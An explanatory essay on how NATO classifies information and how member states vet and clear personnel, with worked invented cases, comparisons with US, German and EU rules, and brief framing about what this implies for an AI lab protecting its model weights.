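# Espionage and security vetting inside NATO, and what they show for a multinational AI lab

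## What does NATO keep secret, and who may see it?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of European and North American states, founded in 1949. It had 32 members as of November 2026 (NATO, 2026). Each member government checks its own citizens and decides which of them to trust with NATO's secrets, and the other 31 accept its decision.

An AI laboratory with staff from several states would have to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Its founders would have to decide whether to check every employee themselves or rely on each government's assurances, as NATO does.

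A personnel security clearance, or clearance for short, is a government's formal decision to trust a person with classified information up to a given level. The person's country of citizenship, which NATO calls the parent nation, normally grants it. The host nation is the member country where a NATO body is located. When a Danish officer takes a post at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, Denmark is the parent nation and grants the clearance, while Belgium is the host nation. Belgium also hosts NATO's political headquarters.

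### Four levels and a nuclear category

NATO bodies produce some NATO information, or others produce it for them. The rest starts as a member's own secret, which that member then releases into the NATO system. The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing*, which dates from when the alliance had 28 members, explains this distinction to Americans about to receive access. A secret that one ally hands to another without a NATO marking stays a national secret. The recipient may add the marking only if the owner confirms in writing that the material is meant for NATO.

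Classified NATO documents carry one of four levels, according to the harm a leak would do. The definitions in the table follow NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012), which bound all members. Bulgaria's state commission for information security (DKSI) lists a later revision, so some of the detailed handling rules may have changed. The definitions specify degrees of harm but not subjects, so the examples only illustrate papers that might fit each level.

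| Level | Effect of a leak | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to NATO | A full plan for defending a member state, with the forces each ally would send |
| NATO SECRET | Grave damage to NATO | An assessment of which allied brigades could not fight within a month |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage to NATO | A report on a fault in a radio that several armies use |
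| NATO RESTRICTED | Detriment to NATO's interests or effectiveness | The working timetable and contact list for an exercise |

The word COSMIC marks a top secret paper as NATO's property, and there is no "NATO TOP SECRET" label. Below the four levels is NATO UNCLASSIFIED, for official papers that belong to the alliance but whose release would do no such harm. Outsiders may see them when that would not be against NATO's interests.

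ATOMAL is a category, added to a document's classification level, for American and British atomic information that the two governments have released to NATO. The American information falls into two legal classes. Restricted Data includes the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, while Formerly Restricted Data mainly concerns their military use, such as the explosive yield of a bomb that allied aircraft would carry. An ATOMAL document may be COSMIC TOP SECRET, NATO SECRET or NATO CONFIDENTIAL, but not NATO RESTRICTED. The access rules are also stricter. An American needs clearance for the corresponding US nuclear data, which for most officials outside the defence department means a separate clearance from the Department of Energy, and an interim clearance is not enough.

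A document's classification level determines how closely it is tracked. COSMIC TOP SECRET papers move only through registries, offices that log every document they receive, send on or destroy. Under the 2012 directive, each registry keeps a list of the names of everyone allowed to see its top secret papers. Once a year its staff account for every top secret paper, including the number of pages, and the national results go to the NATO Office of Security, the headquarters office that coordinates and inspects security across the alliance. Anyone who wants another copy normally has to ask the state or body that issued the original. NATO SECRET papers are also logged, but the recipient may copy them when the work requires it, provided that each copy is numbered and the registry records it. NATO does not require a registry for the two lower levels, and NATO RESTRICTED papers may be kept in a locked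 desk.

A document must be classified at least as high as its most sensitive part, so one secret paragraph can restrict access to forty harmless pages. The directive therefore encourages drafters to move sensitive material into an appendix so that the main text can circulate more widely. A report compiled from many sources may need a higher classification than anything in it, so the compiler has to review the whole report afresh.

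### The people concerned

NATO's political headquarters in Brussels houses the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's senior political body. In March 2024, NATO said roughly 4,000 people worked there full-time. About half of them do not work for NATO. Some 2,000 belong to national delegations or support their countries' military representatives, and another 300 staff the missions of partner countries, which cooperate with the alliance without belonging to it. The building also hosts about 6,000 meetings a year, many with visiting experts, so more people hear NATO business than work there full-time.

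A national delegation works for its own government. According to NATO, its members are civil servants from the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and other departments, and they have diplomatic immunities under an agreement the allies signed in Ottawa in 1951. They read the alliance's papers to argue their government's position and report back.

The International Staff, by contrast, works for the alliance as a whole. Its civilians advise the delegations, support the committees and help carry out the allies' decisions. According to NATO's *International Staff*, all of them are nationals of member countries. The 2024 headcount gave about 1,000 civilians, including the staff of NATO agencies in the building. An undated recruitment page, apparently newer, gives a figure of more than 1,500 for the International Staff alone. Although these civilians work for NATO, each one's own government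 decides whether to grant them security clearance.

Seconded officers have a status between that of the delegations and that of the International Staff. A government lends them to a NATO body for a few years. They take their daily orders there but remain members of their own armed forces and return to them afterwards. In Brussels they make up most of the International Military Staff, which has about 500 people, including some civilians.

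Many more such officers serve at the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), at Casteau near the Belgian city of Mons. SHAPE plans and runs all of NATO's military operations. Its community includes people from all 32 members and several partner nations, according to SHAPE2day's *Newcomers*, a page for arriving families. Its size is less certain than that of the Brussels headquarters, and the available figures support only a rough estimate of somewhere above 1,200 staff. The encyclopedia article *Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe* gives 1,100 personnel for 2003. In June 2026, according to Belga News Agency's *New SHAPE Village opens at NATO headquarters near Mons*, around 1,200 people who work at Casteau were due to move into new housing on the site, not counting colleagues who live elsewhere. The US Army's *SHAPE celebrates 50 years in Belgium* (2017) gives a much larger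 figure, "close to 20,000", but for a community that includes families and possibly former staff.

Some contractors also need access, including ones whose trade has nothing to do with intelligence. Belgian Defence's *Construction of the new HQ for SHAPE* (2025) invited companies to apply for a building contract worth an estimated €610 million, covering new offices for SHAPE and for the agency that runs NATO's communications. Every applicant, and every company in a consortium, had to have its registered office in a NATO country and hold a company-level NATO SECRET clearance. Most subcontractors would need one too, depending on what they do and where on the site they do it. This is presumably because builders learn where the secure rooms and cables are. The contractor should also be there for about eight years, four for construction and another four maintaining the technical equipment at SHAPE.

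The last group, officials who read NATO papers in the member states, is probably the largest, but headquarters headcounts don't include it. The papers go to ministries, general staffs, embassies and defence firms in every member state. Each member has a central registry for NATO documents, with further registries and control points below it in departments and commands. The 2012 directive also allowed an official, if necessary, to put extracts from a NATO document into a national paper for colleagues who had no authorisation for NATO material, as long as those colleagues held a national clearance at the right level and needed the information.

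### What it takes to read a document

A clearance makes a person eligible to read secrets but does not entitle them to see any particular one. The US Department of Defense lists three conditions for an American to see a NATO document: a US clearance at the proper level, a briefing on the rules for that level and type of material, and a need-to-know, which means that the person's task requires the information. Neither rank nor a very high clearance can replace need-to-know. Whoever holds the document must check the recipient's need-to-know before sharing the information on paper, on a screen or in conversation.

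The 2012 directive requires a clearance only for information classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or higher. Access to NATO RESTRICTED, the lowest level, requires only a briefing and an official need, so a fair amount of NATO's routine business reaches people who don't need a clearance under NATO's own rules.

The other control is originator control, the right of the party that produced a secret to decide who else may receive it. The UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) reserves the role of originator for the government or international organisation that owns the information; a company that writes a classified report under contract does not qualify. Only the originator can change the classification, so a reader who thinks it wrong has to ask for a change. Nobody may give the information to a non-member state without the originator's approval.

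Inside the alliance, the right is weaker than its name suggests. Once a state has released a document to NATO, sharing among qualified readers is the default. The holder decides who else within NATO may see it, unless the originator attached restrictions at release. The originator may add a marking that limits distribution or a note that forbids copying, but under the 2012 directive, notes that forbid copying should be used as seldom as possible.

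In an invented example, the Norwegian defence ministry writes an assessment of submarine movements in the North Atlantic. At first it is a Norwegian secret. Norway then decides to share the findings with its allies, so it removes the pages on how its sensors work and marks the rest NATO SECRET. A registry in Oslo logs the document and sends it by cleared courier to a registry in Lisbon, which signs a receipt and logs it too.

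A Portuguese commander who plans naval patrols asks to read Norway's assessment, which is classified NATO SECRET. She gets it because she holds a Portuguese clearance for that level, has been briefed, and needs the assessment for her work. She must refuse to show it to an admiral who outranks her and has a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance, because he deals with pensions and doesn't need it for his work. Unless Norway forbade copying at the outset, she may make a numbered copy for a colleague on the patrol staff who meets the same conditions, without asking Norway first. If she thinks NATO CONFIDENTIAL would have been enough, she can tell Norway so, but she can't change the classification herself. To show the assessment to a visiting officer from Japan, a partner country, she needs Norway's approval, which she must seek through a NATO committee.

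No one in Oslo ever checks the commander's background, and the Norwegians may never learn her name. They have sent her a secret because Portugal decided she could be trusted.

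## How does a member state clear a citizen for NATO work?

Portugal made its decision about the commander under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security*, which sets minimum rules that bind every member. The directive's eighth revision, from November 2020, appears to be the latest. Each government investigates under its own law, through its National Security Authority (the office that protects NATO secrets in that country and is responsible for clearances) or another agency with the same powers.

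Suppose Eva, a 30-year-old Czech logistics planner, is offered a civilian job on the International Staff in Brussels. She holds Czech and Brazilian passports, and she worked in Turin between the ages of 26 and 28. Her future managers have judged that the post requires access to information classified up to NATO SECRET. A NATO security officer sends the Czech security authority a short form with her personal details, the clearance level needed and the reason for it, and asks for confirmation that she holds a clearance. She doesn't yet, so the authority opens an investigation, which requires her knowledge and consent as far as Czech law provides for them.

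### The investigation

For NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET, the enquiries must cover at least the last five years, or the time since the person turned 18 if that is shorter. The enquiries into Eva go back to when she was 25. She fills in a personal questionnaire. The authority verifies her identity and birth details, establishes her current and past citizenships, and assesses whether her past abroad exposes her to foreign pressure. It also searches national security files and criminal records, or comparable police and government records.

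The Brazilian passport calls for "special attention". But if the Czech authority is satisfied that she has no actual or potential conflict of loyalty, a second nationality, even one from outside the alliance, is not in itself a reason to refuse her.

To clear a citizen for COSMIC TOP SECRET, a state must look further into the person's past and gather more kinds of evidence than it must for the lower levels. States may use the additional checks at the lower levels too, where their own law permits.

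| | NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET | COSMIC TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum period | 5 years | 10 years, or 7 with interviews |
| Questionnaire | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Identity and citizenship | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Security and criminal records | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Finances | Optional | Compulsory |
| Education and employment | Optional | Compulsory |
| Military service | Optional | Compulsory for those who served |
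| Interviews | Optional | Expected, but see below |

The directive is unclear about whether interviews are mandatory. Its requirements for COSMIC TOP SECRET include interviews with the applicant and with people who can give an unbiased view of the applicant. But the ten-year period only makes sense for cases without interviews, so a state can apparently clear someone for NATO's most sensitive papers without talking to anyone, as long as it looks back ten years instead of seven.

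The minimum check for NATO SECRET is even less thorough. Eva could pass it without anyone speaking to her former boss or looking at her bank account, although a leak at that level would by definition do grave damage to NATO.

Czech records probably contain little about her two years in Turin. When an investigation has a gap, the authority must make up for it by other means, which may include asking the country where the person lived or worked. The directive does not require the Czech authority to ask Italy, and it sets no standard for how much substitute evidence is enough.

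### Fourteen criteria and no pass mark

The authority then weighs its findings against 14 criteria for judging a person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. Four concern hostile activity: taking part in espionage, terrorism or similar acts; associating with spies, terrorists or threatening foreign organisations; belonging to a group that seeks to overthrow a member state's government by unlawful means; and supporting such a group. Another concerns lying to the investigators or withholding important information from them.

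Four more concern past conduct: crime, alcohol abuse, drug use, and serious or repeated breaches of security rules, including misuse of computer systems. Three concern ways the person could be pressured: behaviour that invites blackmail, exposure to foreign intelligence services directly or through relatives, and serious debt or unexplained wealth. One of the last two covers general dishonesty, disloyalty or indiscretion, and the other covers any illness or mental condition that might seriously impair judgement.

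All 14 leave the decision to the state. A few refer to facts that records might establish, such as a criminal conviction, but NATO does not specify which offences disqualify a person or for how long. Most of the others depend on degree or likelihood. NATO sets no figure for serious debt and no number of years after which past drug use stops mattering. Debts or a vulnerable spouse need not prevent a clearance if the person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability are otherwise beyond dispute.

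If Eva owes €40,000 from a failed business, one authority could refuse her and another could clear her, and both would have followed the directive. Authorities could also differ over relatives, because they should consider family members and others who may influence the applicant only "where appropriate" and as national law allows.

### What the employer receives

The Czech authorities clear Eva for NATO SECRET and send a confirmation to NATO headquarters in Brussels. The directive's one-page template for the confirmation lists her name, date and place of birth, nationality, the government that cleared her, the highest classification level she may see, an expiry date and a contact at the confirming authority. The authorities normally send it through official channels, and Eva may carry it herself only in exceptional circumstances.

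The file stays in Prague. The form has a line for remarks, but the directive does not require the authority to use it, so the security officer in Brussels may never learn about the €40,000. The officer also would not know whether Eva passed easily or after months of doubt.

She still has to attend a briefing and acknowledge her responsibilities, in writing or in another way she cannot later deny. If she starts work more than 12 months after her clearance was issued, NATO must ask Prague whether the clearance is still valid. The same applies after a 12-month break from work for NATO or a member government.

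### Ten years with a clearance

A clearance for NATO CONFIDENTIAL or NATO SECRET may last up to ten years, and one for COSMIC TOP SECRET up to seven. Eva's could therefore last until she is 40. The people best placed to notice a change in her during that time are in Brussels, but the authorities in Prague still control her clearance.

NATO makes the employing body responsible for keeping staff aware of security. It recommends that managers address worrying behaviour, that the body control access to sensitive rooms and computers, and that cleared staff report changes in their personal circumstances. If a relevant concern arises, the body must report it to the authority that issued the clearance. Only the parent nation decides whether the person keeps the clearance. If Prague suspends or revokes Eva's clearance, it must inform her employer immediately, and the employer must cut off her access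 to classified information.

This arrangement depends on the two sides sharing what they know. Prague may have cleared Eva on the assumption that she would pay off her debt. Her manager, who has never seen the file, would have no particular reason to worry if she mentioned a new loan.

Renewing the clearance brings some of the information together. Eva completes another questionnaire, and the NATO body checks it against its own personnel and security records, then sends it to the Czech authority with an account of her conduct. The Czech authority asks Belgium, as host nation, and any other ally where she has lived to check their national records. It then makes a new decision.

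A renewal at COSMIC TOP SECRET must cover the whole time since the last investigation and may include an interview. If the case needs a more detailed investigation, the authority should interview at least two people who can assess the person without bias. Under the directive, states should also consider a more detailed investigation when someone has stayed abroad through more than one renewal. If clearances last seven years, that could be 14 years after the first clearance.

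For the lower levels, the directive does not specify how many years a renewal must cover. If a state reused the five-year minimum from the initial check after a ten-year clearance, it would leave five years of the person's life unexamined.

### Access without the full check

NATO also allows exceptions to the normal procedure, some of which let people start work before an investigation has finished. At 36, Eva wins a promotion to a post that requires COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance. She may start provisionally if she has a current clearance, the process for the higher one has begun, and the NATO body has checked that she has not broken security rules seriously or repeatedly. Alternatively, a parent nation can issue an interim clearance, including to newcomers, if it sees no apparent risk and its law permits.

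The danger in both cases is that interviews or bank records may reveal a problem months after the person has begun reading classified material. NATO can then end the person's access, but they will still know what they have read.

Eva gets the higher clearance at 37, and it expires when she is 44. If the Czech authorities have not completed the renewal by then, her employer may ask for an extension or an interim clearance, where Czech law allows one. The NATO body may also let her keep her access if the Czech authorities confirm that the renewal is still under way and the body accepts the risk. It must review that decision every six months.

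The review does not require a new check on Eva. The body has to ask Prague whether the process is still going on, and the directive sets no limit on how many times it may repeat the review. A backlog in a national capital could therefore stretch a seven-year clearance to eight or nine years without a new full check.

A person may also see information one level above their clearance on a single occasion. The supervisor must justify the need in writing, the access covers only specific items, and an officer of one-star general rank or the civilian equivalent must approve it. Anyone who needs such access repeatedly, or for more than six months, must get the higher clearance. These limits reduce the number of documents at risk, but someone with a NATO SECRET clearance could still read part of a top secret war plan without anyone having examined their finances.

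National law determines whether heads of government, ministers, members of parliament and judges need a clearance. NATO requires only that they receive a briefing and have a need-to-know. The reason is presumably constitutional, since a security service that could deny an elected minister the papers needed for the job would have a veto over its own superiors. As a result, a defence minister with wide access to NATO's plans may have been checked less thoroughly than the clerk who delivers them.

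When an activity requires a native speaker, the head of a NATO body or headquarters division may also give an interpreter without the appropriate clearance access to material up to COSMIC TOP SECRET, even if the interpreter is a citizen of a non-member state. This exception requires a compelling written justification, a briefing, a signed acknowledgement, and limits on documents and computer access, but not a background check. An interpreter from a region where NATO is operating may have relatives there, and pressure through relatives is a reason for concern under the 14 criteria.

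In war, rising international tension or another emergency, a member state or the head of a NATO body may give written authorisation for access to people without the required clearance. The access must be absolutely necessary, and there must be no reasonable doubt about the person. For COSMIC TOP SECRET material, they should choose, whenever possible, someone already authorised for national top secret or NATO SECRET material. But officials would be making these judgements in a hurry, when an enemy has the most to gain from placing someone inside.

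Local security offices keep a record of all these cases except those involving politicians. They must periodically send the NATO Office of Security their records on interim clearances, provisional appointments and interpreters. For one-time and emergency access, the directive requires only the local record.

Citizens of non-member countries who serve in a member's armed forces or government may also see NATO secrets in support of a specified NATO activity. They must have passed an equally rigorous investigation, and the member must have enough legal control over them to hold them accountable. The member must also be willing to share similar secrets of its own with their home country. They may not see ATOMAL material. Canada's permanent residents are an exception, because NATO treats them as nationals of a member state.

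### American and German procedures

If Eva had been American, her route would have been more formal. The US Department of Defense's *Security Clearance Program for U.S. Citizens* (2005) covers Americans whom NATO hires directly, but not federal employees on loan. It requires confirmation of a firm job offer, a standard questionnaire for national security positions, permission to obtain records, and fingerprints, which NATO's directive does not mention. A witness must watch the fingerprinting to confirm that the prints belong to the applicant, and the applicant may not keep the card afterwards.

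The American rules were also stricter on renewal for COSMIC TOP SECRET, requiring a new investigation after five years instead of seven. For the lower levels they used the full ten years. An applicant who already had a US clearance could skip a new investigation if the old one was no more than five years old and the job it was done for had ended within the past two years.

The Department of Defense would have expected Italy to help look into Eva's time in Turin, and would have counted an Italian enquiry as meeting American standards. An applicant facing refusal had a right to due process, and the case went to the department's hearings and appeals office. The NATO directive contains no appeal procedure, so whether an applicant can contest a refusal depends on national law.

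Germany tightened its system in January 2026 with the *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Sicherheitsüberprüfungsgesetzes und zur Änderung beamtenrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), an act published in the federal law gazette. The government had cited a growing danger of spying and sabotage, according to the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2025), the report of the Bundestag committee that examined the bill.

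The new act provides for online checks that NATO's minimum does not include. Investigators may now search public websites and social networks, as far as necessary, even in the basic check. Previously they could search online only in the more extensive types of check, according to a statement on the bill by Cordula Hallmann of the domestic intelligence service. Applicants must list their own websites and social media accounts, with user names, and investigators may automatically compare applicants' photographs with databases.

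German law also goes further on events after the check. From the day they submit their security declaration, applicants must report certain changes in writing without delay, including contact with foreign intelligence services, links to criminal or extremist groups, debt enforcement, insolvency and criminal investigations. They must also report any such changes they learn of in the life of a partner who was part of the check. If Eva were German and her creditors began enforcement against her, national law would require her to report it, whatever her employer in Brussels asked of her.

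The German system leaves room for leniency in other respects. Access to top secret material normally requires the most thorough check, in which the security service must now question at least one referee named by the applicant. But the responsible office, usually in the ministry or agency that employs the person, may accept a lesser check in an individual case, given the nature and length of the work. It may also depart from the security service's opinion on an applicant. The Bundesgesetzblatt text requires the office to give the service its reasons, and the service must keep a record of such cases.

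Under official German guidance, the *Hinweise zur Sicherheitsüberprüfung*, refusing clearance requires a security risk supported by factual indications, for instance of unreliability. Vague unease about an applicant would not meet that test. Before finding that a risk exists, the responsible office must give the person a chance to respond.

Countries also differ in how a national clearance becomes a NATO one. An archived Canadian government manual, *Security requirements for the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, warns that employees with a Canadian clearance do not automatically have access to NATO information. In Britain, a registered sponsor must submit a request through an online portal, according to *International Personnel Security Clearances*, guidance from UKSV, the government's main vetting service. A COSMIC TOP SECRET certificate also requires an email.

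Even two Germans with the same clearance may have gone through different checks, because the older rules on searches still apply to declarations signed before 16 January 2026. Their confirmations would look alike, and so would those of Eva and an American colleague. Their security officer could not tell from the confirmations whose social media accounts had been searched or whose former employer had answered questions.

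## Why do allies accept one another's clearances?

The security officer in Brussels gives Eva and her American colleague the same access anyway, because NATO's members agreed by treaty that each would answer for its own citizens. Government representatives signed this treaty, an agreement on the security of information, in Brussels on 6 March 1997. It replaced a 1952 security agreement in each state once it took effect there. New NATO members have to join it separately. The Finnish government published the text when Finland joined the agreement (Valtioneuvosto, 2023), which took effect for Finland on 23 August 2023.

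Article 2 requires every party to have a National Security Authority and apply standards that ensure "a common degree of protection" for classified information. Under Article 3, each party must clear its own nationals before they start official duties that may involve information classified CONFIDENTIAL or higher. The parties must also help with one another's checks on request, so Italy would have to cooperate if Prague asked about Eva's two years in Turin.

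No article of the agreement explicitly obliges one ally to accept another's clearance. Allies accept them because each ally clears its own nationals. If only Portugal clears the Portuguese, Norway must either rely on Portugal or keep Portuguese officers away from NATO's secrets. NATO's security policy, which Valtioneuvosto published with the agreement, is more specific. To see information classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or higher, a person needs a valid national clearance and confirmation from the competent national authority that they may have access to NATO information. The policy does not require the other allies to approve the person.

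The agreement also has no procedure for refusing a particular member's clearances. A government that loses confidence in the arrangement can leave with a year's notice, but it must still honour its existing obligations.

### One clearance, several countries

Suppose Rui, a Portuguese sonar engineer, takes a job with a company in Bergen that has a NATO SECRET contract. NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* covers people like him in its 2015 revision, which DKSI still lists. The Norwegian authority obtains a clearance or an assurance from Portugal. When the company sends Rui to a classified meeting in Italy, the Italians receive a certificate, an attestation or a standard visit request as proof of his clearance, and they don't investigate him again.

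Rui's clearance lets him into the room, but his hosts can still refuse to show him a report on a different sonar, because he doesn't need it for his work.

If the Norwegian authority later learns that Rui has been meeting a Russian intelligence officer, it must inform Portugal immediately. Portugal then decides whether he keeps his clearance. If it suspends or revokes the clearance, it must tell Norway at once, and the authorities must also notify any other ally that received proof of the clearance, such as Italy. Until Portugal decides, Norway could presumably keep papers from him, but it can't cancel a Portuguese clearance.

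### Where acceptance stops

Some information that allies share has stricter rules. A separate agreement from 1964 governs access to ATOMAL information, the American and British nuclear data. NATO also has special procedures for information from the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US plan for nuclear war. Signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications, is subject to national regulations and to further NATO rules that often go beyond the general policy.

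The 1997 agreement covers a member's own secrets only if the member has given them to NATO, or to another ally in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. If Norway shows Denmark a report on Arctic radar for reasons unrelated to NATO, the two governments decide between themselves who may read it. Article 5 allows such agreements as long as they do not affect the scope of the 1997 agreement. Norway could therefore require stricter vetting for its radar secrets than NATO requires for alliance papers.

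Weapons programmes can exclude allies too. Suppose four members develop a torpedo as a NATO project. An engineer from a fifth member may hold a NATO SECRET clearance, but under the directive the project can release its classified information to other allies only if the participants approve.

The rules for the defence industry also cover nationality and ownership. Before clearing a company for classified work, a state must examine whether foreign owners could control or influence it. The company's security officer must be a citizen of the country where the facility is located or of another NATO country. In exceptional cases, a contractor's employee may start work without a clearance if one can't be granted in time and a major operation would otherwise suffer. The employee must be a citizen of a NATO country, the information can be classified no higher than NATO SECRET, and its originator must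 have approved the exception beforehand.

### People who do not fit the treaty

Article 3 works best for people whose only nationality is that of a NATO member and who have always lived in that country. NATO's directives deal with many of the people who don't fit that description.

If the normal route through Lisbon does not work, Norway may clear Rui itself once he has lived there for five years in a row, provided Norwegian law permits it. The Norwegian authority must check its own records and ask Lisbon to confirm that it knows of nothing that would prevent a clearance. The contract must not involve COSMIC TOP SECRET material. The directive does not specify what happens if Lisbon never replies.

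By then Norway's own records would cover the minimum period for a NATO SECRET investigation but not the longer period for COSMIC TOP SECRET, which may be why the rule excludes that level.

If Rui were also a Canadian citizen, both Portugal and Canada could claim to be his parent nation, and the agreement does not specify which should clear him. The industrial directive recommends that a host nation granting a clearance to someone with several nationalities seek assurances from the other countries "where appropriate", subject to its own security policy. This wording leaves a lot to the host's judgement, but a strict duty to ask could do harm. If Rui's second passport were Russian, an assurance from Moscow would be worthless, and the request would tell Russian officials that he was about to work with NATO secrets.

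Clearances for citizens of non-member countries depend even more on a single ally's judgement. For example, an Irish citizen in the British Army may see some NATO secrets under the conditions described earlier. If he grew up in Ireland, many of the records Britain needed to vet him would be there, and Ireland has no duty to help under Article 3. Companies may also employ citizens of non-member countries on work up to NATO SECRET, and the authority in the company's country decides whether they are suitable.

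### The European Union's version

The EU also relies on national clearances, and 23 states belong to both the EU and NATO. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) sets the rules for the Council, where the member governments' ministers meet. As in NATO, states investigate their own nationals, and they may also investigate foreigners if their law allows it.

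The Council's rules differ from NATO's mainly in how they treat the Council's permanent staff, who work for its secretariat. For them, the national authority sends an assurance that it knows nothing adverse about the person, and the secretariat then decides on access itself. It may later suspend or withdraw access if it learns of a security risk. NATO's rules leave the decision on the clearance entirely to the parent nation.

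| | Staff of a NATO body | Staff of the EU Council's secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The state of nationality | The state of nationality |
| Who makes the formal decision | The same state | The secretariat, after an assurance from the state |
| Longest interval between top secret checks | 7 years | 5 years |
| Period a renewal covers at lower levels | Not specified | All the time since the last check |
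| If a renewal is late | Access may continue, with a review every six months | At most 12 more months, then other duties |

The EU rules would also have been stricter about Eva's time in Italy. They require a check of police records where a person has lived or worked, whereas NATO lets the Czech authority fill the gap by other means. They are also less favourable to dual nationals, giving a non-EU nationality as an example of something that may expose a person to pressure. But member states have to respect the EU rules only in accordance with their own laws, so a state may be able to omit a check that its law forbids.

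The secretariat's extra decision gives it limited power when someone applies. If a state finds something adverse, the applicant may ask for a hearing and the secretariat may ask for clarification, but the secretariat can't grant access if the state confirms its finding. If the state finds nothing, the secretariat receives only the assurance, so it has little basis for disagreeing. Its power matters more once the person has started work, when colleagues may notice something that the home authority can't see. The secretariat can then cut off access without waiting for the home state to act.

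Some of these rules may soon change. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025), the Council's security committee endorsed a replacement in November 2025, but the public version omits the new rules. By October 2026, officials had drafted a declaration to accompany the new decision, which would repeal the old one. The Austrian parliament lists the draft declaration among documents related to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

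### The case for accepting other states' checks

Accepting one another's clearances saves allies a lot of time, because an officer could otherwise face 32 investigations, one for each member state. But a joint vetting office could also avoid this repetition, so the time saved does not by itself show that each state should clear its own citizens.

Access to records is a better reason. A joint office looking into Rui's youth in Portugal would still have to ask the Portuguese authorities for the police files and rely on what they sent. Portuguese investigators can search those files directly and question his former employers in Portuguese. This advantage shrinks when someone has spent years abroad, which the five-year rule for industry partly reflects.

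Sovereignty matters most for people who represent their governments. If Greece and Turkey could refuse clearances to each other's delegates, a dispute between them could determine who argues for each country in Brussels. This reasoning is weaker for the International Staff, who work for the alliance as a whole. The EU's example suggests that an international employer can make its own decisions about its staff while governments keep control over their diplomats.

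Privacy law also helps keep vetting files within the state that compiled them. The files may contain bank records, medical details and statements from relatives or former colleagues, who may have spoken to one government on the understanding that 31 others would not read their statements. But applicants can pass on information about themselves. At the EU Council, the secretariat forwards its employees' completed questionnaires to the national authorities, so an employer can handle some of this material. NATO could likewise let its employing bodies see more than a one-page confirmation without asking states to hand over their files.

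### The case against

The 1997 agreement does not entitle an ally to read another ally's file on a person. Article 3 requires allies to help a state that asks for assistance with its own checks.

If allies shared their vetting files, another ally might notice Eva's €40,000 debt and question Prague's decision to clear her. But her file would not help if she had deceived the investigators, or if a foreign service recruited her after the check. Sharing files would therefore correct careless decisions more often than it would expose a capable spy.

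A more serious objection is that the least careful member sets the level of protection for everyone. This is only partly true, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 people in each of the 32 member states read the same NATO SECRET paper. In 31 states, one cleared person in 10,000 is a spy, while in the careless state it is one in 1,000. The 620 readers in the careful states would include 0.062 spies on average, and the 20 in the careless state would include 0.02. The total is 0.082, which means roughly a one in twelve chance that a spy reads the paper. The careless state accounts for about a quarter of that risk. If it became as careful as the others, the total would fall only to 0.064, because most of the risk comes from the many readers in other states.

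However, the calculation assumes that foreign services recruit without regard to where vetting is weak. A service that knows which state checks least thoroughly can concentrate on that state. If it raised the share of spies among that state's cleared officials to one in 100, the state's 20 readers would include 0.2 spies on average, more than three times as many as the other 620 readers together. Better vetting in the 31 careful states would then make little difference. The paper's originator could reduce the risk much more by keeping it from the careless state.

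## What can NATO's own security offices do?

NATO has three bodies that might notice a careless member state or a spy with a valid clearance. Member states agree on the security rules in the Security Committee. The NATO Office of Security checks whether states and NATO bodies follow them, and Allied Command Counterintelligence looks for spies within the military command. But only governments can withdraw a suspect's clearance or make an arrest.

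### The committee that writes the rules

Each member's National Security Authority sends representatives to the Security Committee, also known as AC/35 after the code on its papers. The Czech authority that cleared Eva therefore helps write the rules it has to follow. According to NATO's *Security Committee* (2022), the committee approves the directives on personnel, buildings, documents, industry and computer systems, but can only recommend changes to the broader security policy. Its senior members meet at least twice a year, and it reports to the North Atlantic Council at least once a year.

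The NATO Security Committee used a silence procedure to adopt its *Directive on Physical Security* (2008) and its *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024), which covers computers and communications. The chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft takes effect unless a member objects in time. A single objection can hold it up, so a directive is likely to contain only what every member will tolerate. This may be why the rules on clearances leave so much to national law. If one country's law forbade investigators to look at bank records for a NATO SECRET clearance, its government would have good reason to object to a directive that required such checks.

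### The office that inspects

The NATO Office of Security is based at the Brussels headquarters. Its director chairs the Security Committee, and its staff support the committee's daily work. According to a NATO vacancy notice, the office belongs to the division led by the Assistant Secretary General for Intelligence and Security, and the director serves as a deputy to that official. NATO does not appear to publish the size of the office.

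Some staff of the NATO Office of Security guard the Secretary General or the headquarters, while others develop security policy and audit how states apply it. According to another NATO notice, the Security Intelligence Branch handles counterintelligence policy and the security of headquarters personnel, particularly when they travel on duty. Its Personnel Security Office handles vetting, presumably by exchanging requests and confirmations with authorities such as the one in Prague. NATO also employs a headquarters security officer, who applies the building's own regulations and conducts investigations. When classified papers leak or go missing, the Office of Security coordinates the inquiry with the national authorities concerned.

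The office's staff also need clearances from their home countries, so everyone who audits the member states' vetting was cleared by one of those states.

### What an inspection involves

The audits cover personnel, buildings, documents, computer systems and industry. NATO does not appear to publish a timetable, so it is unclear how often it audits each member. An inspection in Skopje in May 2012, while North Macedonia was still a candidate for membership, covered the national security directorate and the registries at ministries and other state bodies, according to the Directorate for Security of Classified Information's *Inspection visit by the NATO Office of Security (NOS)* (2012).

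An audit is better at finding a weak system than at finding a spy. Inspectors visiting Lisbon, for example, might discover that a ministry's registry can't account for three top secret papers, or that 200 officials are working with expired clearances. They could learn either without opening anyone's vetting file. But if a Portuguese official had lied convincingly about a Russian contact, even an inspector who read the file might find nothing wrong, because the Portuguese investigators would have followed every rule.

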